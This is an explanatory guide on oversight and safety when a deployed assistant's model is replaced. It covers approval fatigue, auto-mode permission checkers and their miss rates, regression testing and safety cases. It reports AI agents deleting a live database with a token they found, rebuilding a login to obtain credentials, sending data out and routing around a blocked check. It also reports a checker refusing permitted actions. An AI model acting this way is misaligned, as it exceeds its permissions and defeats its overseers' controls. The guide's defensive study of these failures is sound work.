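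How well a guard works after a model upgrade depends on its type. A classifier that looks for forbidden content may be little affected, since it checks the text regardless of its source. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers that guarded different Claude models and expected the difference in models to matter little, because earlier work had found that the strength of the system depends largely on the classifier. A probe measures the internal activity of one particular model, so its maker has to train a new one for each new model. A company that rents its model cannot do this and depends on the provider. Other safeguards fall in between. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that a safeguard that reduced successful attacks on their first model did not do so on the second, even with identical inputs.

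Upgrading the guard along with the main model addresses the guard's weakness but may enlarge the blind spot the two share, especially if the shop uses the same new model for both jobs. A separate guard from another developer, combined with some fixed rules, is a better choice as long as the shop measures what the whole stack misses.

The guard can also change without anyone deciding to change it. Yang requested one version of Claude Opus as a judge and received an older one in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign was a field that recorded which model had answered. A shop that does not log that field could easily blame its new assistant for problems caused by a change in the guard.

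## How can a system act on its own without a person approving every step?

When guardrails cannot settle a case, builders usually pass it to a person. In the most cautious design, a person approves every action that matters. This protects the shop only if reviewers notice the bad requests, and it gives up much of the benefit of having an agent. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, Mehta and Agarwal (2026) describe a year of running an agent at Microsoft and point out that a person who approves everything is still "operating the system one click at a time".

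### The cost of approving everything

Suppose the shop's assistant handles 5,000 tasks a day and each involves two consequential actions, such as a refund and a change to an order, for a total of 10,000 approvals. A reviewer who spends a minute on each and works eight hours without a break gets through 480, so the shop needs about 21 reviewers. If people review only the 3% of actions that are irreversible, one reviewer can finish all 300 in five hours.

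The 21 reviewers would also rarely see a harmful task. If one task in 10,000 causes harm, as with the better model in the earlier example, the shop gets one harmful task every two days. Each reviewer would see one about every 42 working days, after approving about 20,000 harmless requests.

### How well people catch bad requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test, in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work with an agent without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A reviewer at the shop would pass 50 prompts within the first hour. At a 5% catch rate, the shop's 21 reviewers would together stop one harmful task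 every 40 working days.

Two smaller studies found better results. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant that sometimes went beyond its task, for example by reading private messages.

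| Study | Share of requests that were bad | Bad requests that people approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 86% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | Half | 55% |
| Hossain and colleagues, most helpful display | Half | 24% |
| Yan, people who approved every action | 7 of 18 | 40% |

Anthropic sells the alternative to manual approval, so it has an interest in the result. Its testers also had no project of their own at stake, so a careful owner would probably do better than 13.6%. But people check more carefully when many requests are bad, and the shop's reviewers would see hardly any bad ones, so the lower error rates in the table are optimistic for the shop.

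People approve fewer unsafe actions when the approval prompt gives more context. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the ordinary prompt described only the next step. Unsafe approvals fell from 55% to 32.5% when the prompt also showed the exact action, the user's original restriction and a log of what had happened so far. They fell to 24% when the display combined these facts into one statement of the overall effect, though this further drop could be due to chance. Decisions took about twice as long as with the ordinary prompt (a median of 33 seconds instead of 16), and people approved slightly fewer harmless requests. When the assistant asks to pay the last $20 on the coffee machine, the shop's prompt should therefore show that three conversations have now produced $120 in refunds for it.

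Asking people less often may not be enough to make them careful. Yan let some participants set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for kinds of action such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. They saw 11 prompts on average, compared with 18 for people who had to approve every action, but their rate of blocking excessive actions was about 20 percentage points lower. The session was short, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of cutting 10,000 prompts to 300. Still, the shop should test its one reviewer with planted bad requests and not assume that a shorter queue gets more attention.

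People also switch off approvals that interrupt them too often. Anthropic reported that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt did not explain what the command would do.

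Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that even among those who carefully reviewed most of an agent's code, 61% often approved some of its actions without a close look.

### Grading actions

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. In its mathematical model, which the paper did not test on people, a guard that sends a reviewer 500 actions a day can produce a worse outcome than one that sends five. Human review should therefore be reserved for the actions where a mistake would be most serious, which depends on how severe the harm would be and whether anyone can undo the action.

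| | Minor harm | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| Can be undone | Correcting a delivery note: let it run | Changing the price of every kettle: delay it and keep the old prices |
| Cannot be undone | Sending a routine reply: let it run behind a guardrail | Giving an address to a new courier firm: ask a person |

Reversibility alone would be a poor test of which actions need a person's approval. Nobody can unsend a message, so a reviewer would have to approve every routine reply. An action that is reversible at first can also stop being so. If a system sets the wrong price for kettles, a shop can restore the old price in seconds, but it may have sold 200 at a tenth of that price before anyone notices.

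Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million tool calls, of which only 0.8% appeared irreversible. However, Claude classified the calls with limited information about each customer's system, and nearly half of them came from software engineering, where version control makes changes easy to undo. The 3% in the shop's calculation is an assumption that its developers would have to check against their own logs.

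### Limiting what a mistake can do

For actions that no person reviews, the shop can combine several measures, each of which limits a different harm.

| Measure | In the shop | Harm that it limits | Harm that it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial run | The assistant drafts supplier orders, and staff read the list before it sends any | Visible mistakes in quantity, price or recipient | Side effects that the trial does not reproduce |
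| Delayed execution | Orders go out at six in the evening | Mistakes that somebody notices in time | Mistakes that nobody notices, and the cost of waiting |
| Undo and backups | Developers can restore the stock database | Lost or altered records | Disclosed addresses, and work done since the last backup |
| Spending limits | $50 per refund and a ceiling for the day | The total amount of money lost | Small wrong payments, and harm that isn't financial |
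| Short-lived credentials | A key pays one refund on one order and then expires | Theft and reuse of the key | A wrong refund paid with the right key |
| Weaker or narrower model | A small model sorts complaints by topic | Harmful routes that take more skill to find | Misunderstandings and planted instructions |

Trial runs make good use of people's attention. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of the difference must come from users rejecting plans because of personal preference, but plans are also easier to judge than commands. The agent may still depart from the plan afterwards, so the shop should send exactly the orders that staff read.

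A delay is useful only if it is longer than the time people take to notice a mistake. Someone might notice a wrong price on the shop's front page within an hour, but the Philadelphia police did not learn of the false murder tip for 81 days.

A system needs a limit on total spending as well as on each payment, since 5,000 tasks at $50 each could cost $250,000 in a day. Spending limits also do little to prevent small purchases that nobody asked for. In Yan's study, about a third of the participants who approved every action accepted an unrequested $12 insurance policy or $25 lounge pass.

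Using a weaker model is the least dependable of these measures. Planted instructions worked more often on Haiku 4.5, the weakest Claude 4.5 model, than on the strongest, and Haiku 4.5 was the model that submitted the false police tip. A small model is safest where its output can do very little. For example, if it may only choose one of eight topics for a complaint, and the harness discards any other answer, the worst it can do is file the complaint under the wrong topic.

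### The deletion of a company's database

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting some storage, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. That storage held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds. Information Age reports that PocketOS at first lost three months of reservations, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the company was out of service for 30 hours.

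PocketOS rented its storage from a company called Railway. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. When a person deleted storage through Railway's website, the company kept it for 48 hours in case they changed their mind, but when a program sent the same request, Railway deleted the storage immediately. The request also made the customer's backups appear to be gone. Railway later recovered all the data and now delays deletions by programs for 48 hours too.

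If that delay had existed in April, the agent would have made the same mistake, but PocketOS could have cancelled the deletion as soon as its bookings disappeared. A token limited to the test environment would have prevented the deletion. An approval prompt might have helped less than either, because the command identified the storage only by a string of letters and digits, so a reviewer could not have told from it that the database was live. An undo would not have helped if the agent had published the rental companies' customer records instead of deleting them.

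Railway could have found the gap earlier, because another customer's storage had disappeared in the same way on April 13. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told that customer that the 48-hour recovery window covered only deletions made through the website.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said that the company had been using the best model on sale, but a better model later made a similar mistake. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July the newer Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data. The shop should keep its backups where the assistant's credentials do not work, and practise restoring them.

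### Microsoft's year with the Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud services. Microsoft runs more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services and says they save over 20,000 engineering hours a month. Mehta and Agarwal describe four failures, none involving an attacker, that changed the agent's design.

| What the agent did | What Microsoft changed |
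|---|---|
| When its access token expired, it rebuilt the login procedure from the harness's own code, got a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens | The harness now runs where the agent can't read it, and real credentials never enter the agent's environment |
| Unable to read a screenshot, it sent the image to a free text-recognition service on the internet | The agent's environment blocks outgoing connections unless Microsoft has allowed them |
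| It came across a customer's password in some code, repeated it in its report and stored it in memory, adding a reminder to leave it alone | Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets before the model reads them |
| When two of five safety checks became unavailable, it relied on a similar past case and shut down a virtual machine | Every change to a live system now needs a person's approval |

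Inside its own small virtual machine, the agent is free to read files, install packages and run whatever code it writes. A tool that needs a credential receives a stand-in that is useless elsewhere. A separate program exchanges the stand-in for a real credential as the request leaves. Each stand-in works only once, for one operation at one destination.

The agent also cannot do anything for a user that the user lacks permission to do. Someone with read-only permission cannot use it to restart a server or teach it something that later affects an administrator's session. In the shop, a customer's message could not change how the assistant behaves when a manager is using it.

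Although the article argues against approving every step, Microsoft's agent still needed approval in August to make changes to live systems. It could read freely but could not delete anything. Microsoft is building a separate guard that will score each proposed action on the operation, its target, and whether the evidence for it is current and corroborated. Low-risk actions will then go ahead without approval. For example, the guard might let the agent restart a test server that has stopped responding, but it would refer a payment server restart based on an old log to a person. The article describes the guard as the least settled part of the design and gives no results for it.

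Letting an agent read freely also carries risks. The agent was only trying to read something when it sent out the screenshot and when it memorised the password. This is another reason for the shop to limit order lookups as strictly as refunds.

Microsoft continues to find gaps. In one recent case, the company had blocked an action in one tool, but the agent could still perform it through another route that skipped the check. Mehta and Agarwal expect better models to make fewer mistakes and to justify letting more actions run unattended. They do not expect better models to reduce the damage a mistake causes.

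### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code originally asked its user before running commands or changing files. In auto mode, a second model handles most approvals instead. This mode became the default on most plans in August and is now the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Tools that only read run without a check, and so do edits inside the user's project, because version control can reverse them. The second model judges nearly everything else.

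Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool output. The agent therefore cannot persuade it to approve a bad action, and instructions planted in a web page do not reach it. If the model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

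The system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees. At that rate, it would wrongly block 40 of the shop's actions a day, which one reviewer could handle in less than an hour. It missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had actually attempted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

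In the test with 1,053 people, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers refused only six commands that it had allowed, so adding a person like them to check what the second model allowed would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point.

Outside researchers found much weaker protection when the user's permission was unclear. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the second models in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. In some tasks, the user asked the agent to clean up old files without saying whose files it could delete.

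| Product | Forbidden actions approved, original request | Same actions judged again, original request | Same actions, with the limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 67% | 8% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 92% | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 80% | 20% |

The results are compatible with Anthropic's. A command that would wipe a disk is dangerous whoever asks for it, but deleting a colleague's old files is wrong only if the user did not mean to include them. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor anything the tools had returned. A reviewer who saw only that material, whether human or automated, could not have known the rule and would have had to guess.

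Using a stronger model to check actions did not solve the problem. Codex's checker approved 77 of the 84 forbidden actions with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. When Claude Code used Claude Opus 5.5 as its checker, the number of forbidden actions it missed fell from 10 to 1, but only because the model refused to answer whenever it had to give a reasoned judgement, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions, up from 23.

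Stating the limits worked far better. The checkers made fewer errors of both kinds, and the agents proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs when they repeated the tasks with the limits in their instructions. The shop should therefore tell both the assistant and its checker which orders, amounts and customers a task covers, and enforce the same limits in the refund service.

Microsoft and Anthropic disagree about what the second model should read. Microsoft plans to have it judge whether the evidence for an action is sound, which requires reading the tools' output. Anthropic withholds that output because it may contain planted text. In tests by Yang and colleagues across nine models, adding the tools' output did not reduce misses when the limits were unstated, but cut them from 9% to 2% when the limits were explicit. This favours Microsoft's approach where the rules are clear, though the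 tests did not include text written to deceive the second model.

The two companies' advice for live systems differs less than their defaults do. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Auto mode was designed for a developer's project, where version control can reverse most edits and a person is usually nearby. When a shop's system pays refunds overnight, version control can't reverse the payments and no one is nearby.

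### Changing autonomy after an upgrade

An upgrade may justify fewer approvals if the new model makes fewer mistakes. But the most that the shop can lose before somebody steps in depends on other things:

largest loss = actions per day × largest loss per action × days until somebody notices

If a system issues 1,000 refunds a day of up to $50 each and nobody notices a problem for two days, it can lose at most $100,000. Capping total refunds at $5,000 a day reduces the maximum loss to $10,000, and both figures stay the same if the model is replaced.

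Developers seem to want this kind of assurance as well. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible. The shop could use the following rule:

1. On the day of an upgrade, the new model gets no permission that the old one lacked. Where the old model acted alone because of its good record, staff check a sample of the new model's actions until it has a record of its own.
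2. The shop then widens one kind of action at a time. It does so only if the new model has done well on that kind of action and the owner could bear the largest loss. Raising the refund limit from $50 to $100 can double that loss unless a daily ceiling holds it down.
3. Serious actions that nobody can undo stay with a person, however good the model's record.
4. The shop narrows the model's permissions at once if a harmful action gets through, a practice restore fails, or the model reaches a forbidden result by a route that the limits do not cover. It does not wait to find out whether the new model was to blame, because a few days of extra approvals cost much less than a second disclosed address.

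## What has to be checked when the model is replaced?

Tight permissions limit the harm a new model can do, but the shop still has to decide whether to install it. The obvious test is to compare average scores. Suppose the old model decides 90% of complaints correctly. On 5% of all complaints, the new model is wrong where the old one was right, and on 8% it is right where the old one was wrong:

new score = old score − cases lost + cases gained = 90% − 5% + 8% = 93%

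Although the average has improved, if the shop handles 1,000 complaints a day, 50 customers a day now get a wrong decision where the old model would have given them a right one. These new errors are called regressions. They can do disproportionate harm because they may be concentrated in one group, such as customers with warranty claims, and staff have learned to watch for the old model's mistakes, not these.

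### Lost cases behind a better average

In October, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) measured such losses in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*. They had 23 models from four developers grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3, and compared the results with human grades. The instructions stayed the same across models. One set asked for a grade directly, and the other asked the model a list of questions about the passage, with software calculating the grade from its answers.

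| Replacement | Instructions | Exact agreement with people | Passages lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | Direct | 55.8% to 35.6% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | List of questions | 39.0% to 45.1% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | Direct | 46.8% to 54.1% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | Direct | 45.0% to 46.7% | 2.3% |

The agreement figures come from one of two test collections, and the losses cover both. The losses must be shares of all passages, not of the older model's correct grades as the paper words it. If GPT-5 Mini had lost only 28% of its predecessor's correct grades, the score would have fallen from 55.8% by at most 16 points, but it fell by 20. GPT-5 Mini therefore lost nearly half of the grades its predecessor got right. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite lost about a tenth, although it was a clear improvement on average.

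The same GPT replacement lowered agreement under one set of instructions and raised it under the other. A company therefore learns little from another company's experience with the same upgrade and has to run the test with its own instructions.

To find out why newer models failed cases that older ones had passed, Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash compare the reasoning of older and newer Gemini Flash models, and checked 50 of its verdicts themselves. Under the direct instructions, the newer model most often fixated on a single detail of the passage (31% of regressions). Under the list of questions, the newer model reasoned soundly in 18% of regressions but then gave a grade that contradicted its reasoning. In the shop, a model might work out that a refund is due and then send "refuse", and a harness that reads only the decision would not detect the contradiction.

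Grading search results and deciding refunds both involve applying written criteria to text, but they are different tasks. The researchers also deliberately left the instructions unchanged, and a company that rewrote them for each new model would probably recover some of the losses.

Resistance to harmful requests can also fall when a model is replaced. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, put the same 726 hostile prompts to four models and later to their successors, and had people rate the answers for harm. Attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5 than GPT-4o, and more often against Claude Sonnet 4.5 than Claude Sonnet 3.5, but less often against Mistral's Pixtral after its update. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the size of these changes, so only their direction is safe to use. Claude remained the safest of the four families and Pixtral the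 most vulnerable. A buyer could therefore have used the old results to choose the safer supplier, but not to assume that its next model would be as safe.

A signal that predicted which questions an updated model would newly get wrong would save a lot of testing. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (August 2026) tested possible signals on five updates of small open-weight models, using multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. The new model's confidence in its answer was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, adding a measure of how differently the two models rated the same text helped more often. No signal was best for every update, and combining several rarely beat the best one alone.

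The lost cases also included some that the old model had not found hard, so the shop has to retest more than the borderline complaints. Sheng and Lu suggest sending the cases most at risk back to the old model. Their demonstration is a proof of concept, and it needs access to the models' internal numbers, which a shop that rents a closed model mostly doesn't have.

### Changes behind an unchanged name

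A provider can also replace the model even if the shop changes nothing. The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026) reported on September 10 that the Chinese company DeepSeek would send every request for its V4 Pro model to the smaller V4.1 Flash from September 14, with no date for a new Pro model. A shop that had tested V4 Pro would have had four days to test the substitute, and its software would have kept requesting V4 Pro after the switch.

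DeepSeek announced its change, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence of unannounced ones. The researchers sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 hosted models from ten providers and recorded the probabilities each model gave its most likely next tokens. These probabilities always fluctuate slightly, but a sudden, lasting shift means that the model, or the system that runs it, has changed. In a little over four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the hosted models. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which many companies host, and none affected the 19 models hosted by OpenAI. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two would not give details, though one of those said that it makes changes regularly.

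Only about a quarter of the hosted models that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) could reach on one large marketplace return token probabilities. Their paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, therefore presents a check that needs only the model's ordinary output. It uses prompts on which two answers are almost tied, so even a tiny change in the model can change which one it gives. Over 23 days, the check detected persistent changes in 8 of 53 hosted models. One of these matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected the name of one Mistral model to a different, larger model.

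Neither method can distinguish a new model from new hardware, and a detected shift may not change any refunds. The second study also focused on cheap services. But the checks cost almost nothing (about 50 cents a year per model for hourly monitoring in the second study), so the shop has little reason not to run one.

Even if a model stays the same, its answers can get worse when something around it changes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the systems that ran its models in August and September 2025. In the worst hour, 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a different purpose. Anthropic's benchmarks and small trial releases did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent in spring 2026 to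 three problems in the harness: a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and an instruction to keep answers short. The instruction had passed several weeks of testing, but a broader set of tests later showed that it lowered the score on one measure by 3%.

### A replacement procedure

These cases suggest the following order of work for the shop.

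1. The shop asks for a dated version of the model, not a name that always points to the newest one. It records the instructions, tool descriptions, reasoning setting and harness version with it, and logs which model answered each request. A daily automatic check looks for silent changes.
2. It sets pass marks before it sees any results, with a separate mark for each kind of risk. Chishti and colleagues call these production contracts. The shop might require 95% correct refund decisions, correctly formatted tool calls every time and no disclosed addresses. A high score on refunds then cannot make up for a leaked address.
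3. It runs both models on a regression set, a permanent collection of cases whose right outcome it knows, including every past incident. Each case runs several times. In a small trial with 25 programming prompts, Chishti and colleagues found that some answers passed in one run and failed in the next.
4. It adds fresh cases. Developers tend to adjust the instructions until the regression set passes, after which the set no longer shows how the assistant treats new customers. Staff decide a sample of recent complaints without seeing either model's answer, and the shop compares.
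5. It measures how many outcomes have changed, and someone reads the changed cases.
6. It tests for abilities that the old model lacked.
7. It releases the new model to a small share of customers, with the old limits in place, and changes nothing else during that time. Anthropic's faults in both years overlapped, and the mixture of symptoms made each one harder to trace.
8. It keeps the old model ready and decides beforehand what will trigger a return to it, such as one disclosed address or a fall below any pass mark.

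For the fifth step, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define a simple drift statistic:

D = Pr[old outcome ≠ new outcome]

An outcome here is the type of decision, such as paying, refusing or passing the case to staff. If the assistant in the opening example can only pay or refuse, D is 13% (the 5% lost plus the 8% gained), although the score rose by only 3 points. On a regression set of 1,000 cases, staff would have 130 changed cases to read. Most of those changes are improvements, so a large D isn't a failure in itself. Abbas and colleagues point out that D doesn't count changes within one type of outcome. A refund of $350 where the old model paid $35 counts as no change, so the shop has to check amounts separately.

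Some of D is noise, and running the old model twice on the same cases measures how much. If the two runs give different outcomes on 2% of cases, a D of 3% is little evidence that the new model behaves differently.

The number of cases matters too. With 100 cases, the shop would expect about 5 lost and 8 gained, but a split at least that uneven would occur more than half the time even if the two models were equally good. With 1,000 cases, 50 lost and 80 gained would be strong evidence of a real improvement, since chance alone would produce such a gap about once in 100 tries. Someone should still read the 50 lost cases.

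Rolling back to the old model doesn't recover refunds that the new model has paid, or delete the notes it has written on customers' records, which the old model will then read. It fixes the cases that the new model had started getting wrong, but also gives up those it had started getting right. Noticing that a rollback is needed also takes time. Anthropic, for example, introduced one of its 2025 faults on August 25 and reversed it on September 2. The provider may have retired the old model by then, so the shop should find out the retirement date before it switches and leave enough time for the trial.

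### How many clean trials are enough?

Some failures, such as giving a stranger a customer's address, should almost never happen. Suppose the shop tests for this and sees no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, then:

chance of no failures in n trials = (1 − p)^n

For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 clean trials is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A higher rate would make a clean run even less likely, so if the shop runs 3,000 trials without a failure, it can put the rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the failure rate after n clean trials is about 3/n at the same confidence level.

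| Clean trials | Failure rate ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 or more |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 or more |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 or more |

If one trial fails, the shop would need more trials to support the same claim of less than 1 in 1,000: about 4,700, with no second failure.

The rule is easy to misuse. Running 100 cases 30 times each does not count as 3,000 trials, because a model that handles a case well once will probably do so again, and cases outside those 100 remain untested. The trials also have to resemble real use. If all 3,000 are polite messages about kettles, the results put no limit on how often the assistant fails when someone tries to trick it.

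A limited release provides realistic cases, but slowly. If 5% of the shop's 1,000 daily conversations go to the new model, collecting 3,000 conversations takes 60 days. Staff have to check every one, because failures they miss would otherwise be counted as successes. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 600 days, and the provider will have released several more models by then. For failures that rare, the shop has to rely on limits outside the model, such as the ownership check on orders.

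### New abilities

A regression set is built from the shop's past cases, so it will not reveal a new ability in the replacement model, such as writing a working database command.

Small updates can bring such abilities. Human and automated reviewers had missed the bug that deleted the reasoning of Anthropic's model. After Anthropic found it, the company gave the faulty code to two versions of Claude as a test. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it was also given the related code, but Claude Opus 4.6, released about two months earlier, did not. This is only one bug, chosen afterwards, but a model that can find a subtle fault in Anthropic's code might also find one in the shop's refund service.

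A gain in capability should therefore trigger a review of the inability assumptions that the shop has written down. Several events could start one:

- The model's maker reports a large improvement in hacking, in long tasks or in using computers.
- The logs show the new model reaching a familiar outcome through a sequence of tool calls that the old one never used.
- Developers give the assistant a new tool or a bigger budget for reasoning.
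- An open-weight model gains an ability that matters to an attacker. The shop needs this review even if it keeps its old assistant.

In the review, testers tell the new model to attempt each forbidden action in a copy of the shop with fictional customers and no internet access.

| Assumption | Test | If the model succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will find the internal page that has no login | Ask the model to list every address it can reach | Add a login |
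| The model makes one refund request per conversation | Ask it to get a customer $120 despite the $50 limit | Count refunds by order and customer |
| The model cannot change the stock database | Ask it to make a sold-out kettle available | Remove the shared password |

The remedy in each row is a limit outside the model. Telling the model not to look for the page would add another assumption to retest at the next upgrade.

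A single success disproves an assumption that the model can't do something, but the assumption remains unproven however many attempts fail, because a differently worded request, a better tool or more time might succeed. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate only under the conditions that the shop tested. If the limit in the last column is easy to add, as a login is, the shop should add it without waiting for the test.

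### How rules treat a changed model

Regulators have had to decide when a changed product counts as a new one. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices settle this in advance with a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave it that power in December 2022. In December 2024, the FDA issued final guidance on these plans for devices that use AI, and it reissued the guidance in August 2025. A plan describes the intended changes, the protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use.

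This suits a program for reading X-rays that its maker retrains each year on more images, but it fits a general model from another company much less well. Under the guidance, changes should be specific enough for the maker to verify and validate, and nobody can describe next year's foundation model that precisely. A maker could write down the tests that any replacement must pass, but it could not list the new abilities a replacement might have.

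Under the European Union's AI Act, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". This is a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters its intended purpose. A customer who makes such a change takes on the legal duties of a provider, so a hospital that replaced the model in a high-risk system it had bought could become responsible for the whole system.

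Much depends on what counts as planned, which the definition does not settle. A provider could argue that it foresaw "the next version of the model" in its documents, but this seems weak if the assessment never examined what a stronger version might do. Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Companies need to check which dates are now in force.

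The shop probably falls outside both schemes, because a kettle refund is neither a medical treatment nor one of the Act's listed high-risk uses. It can still use the FDA's idea of agreeing on the tests before the change.

Both schemes assume that somebody knows the system has changed. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, point out that a bank's AI agent may have passed its checks yesterday and be running on a different model today, even though the bank didn't decide to change it. Banks keep inventories of the models they use and each model's approval status. The paper proposes an inventory that regularly queries the provider for the running version, changes an agent's status when the version changes, and stops any agent whose approval has lapsed. This would detect only the changes the provider reports, so the shop would add its own daily check. Instead of stopping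 the assistant when the model changes, the shop could let it keep answering questions while staff approve every refund until the regression set has run.

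## How can a builder show that the system is safe, and for how long?

The shop can see from a version log that its model has changed, but not which of its reasons for trusting the assistant still hold. To work that out, it needs to have written those reasons down in a safety case. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) note in *Safety Cases* that six industries in the UK already present safety evidence this way. In their version for AI, each case covers a fixed period, the deployment window, and anyone who wants to extend it must reassess the system.

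### A safety case for the shop's assistant

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* describes the usual form of a safety case, which consists of claims, evidence and an argument. A claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. Evidence, such as a test result, establishes facts. The argument gives the reasons why the evidence supports the claim. Without an argument, a reader can't tell what a set of passed tests was supposed to show.

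The shop's main claim has to specify a use, some harms and a period. For example, the shop might claim that for the next six months the assistant can handle complaints without paying out more than $5,000 in refunds a day or showing a customer another customer's order. The table supports this with smaller claims, and its last column lists the conditions under which each one lapses.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Lapses when |
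|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refunds cannot exceed $5,000 a day | The payment connection keeps the total and refuses the rest, and the model cannot reach the key | Tests at the ceiling, and a list of every program that holds the key | The assistant gains another way to pay, or someone edits the connection |
| 2. A customer cannot see another customer's order | The order service takes the customer's identity from the login | Tests with two accounts, and a review of the code | Order data becomes available by another route |
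| 3. Fewer than 1% of refunds are wrong | The model applies the policy correctly to ordinary claims | Staff checked 300 recent refunds and found none wrong | The model, its instructions, the policy or the kind of claim changes |
| 4. The assistant cannot alter the stock database | The model cannot write a working command | Testers asked it to, and it failed | The model improves, or gets a new tool or more time to reason |

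The first two arguments are deductive, so if the stated facts are true, the claims hold whichever model the shop rents. The third is statistical and applies only to the model that staff checked. The fourth depends on a weakness in the current model. When a new model arrives, the shop keeps the first two claims, collects new evidence for the third and abandons the fourth. The shop would do better to remove the shared database password now and replace the fourth argument with one like the first.

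The table has no row about false promises because the shop has no good argument that the assistant will never make one. The shop should state this gap in its safety case.

Some common safety arguments are weaker than they look. *A Structured Approach* describes a company that infers an updated model is safe because it scores at least as well on safety benchmarks as two predecessors that had run safely for over a year. This inference would not support the shop's third claim, because a model can score better on average and still make new errors. Clymer and colleagues recommend that reviewers also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. The shop could ask a developer who did not build the assistant to write one.

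### Which arguments last as models improve?

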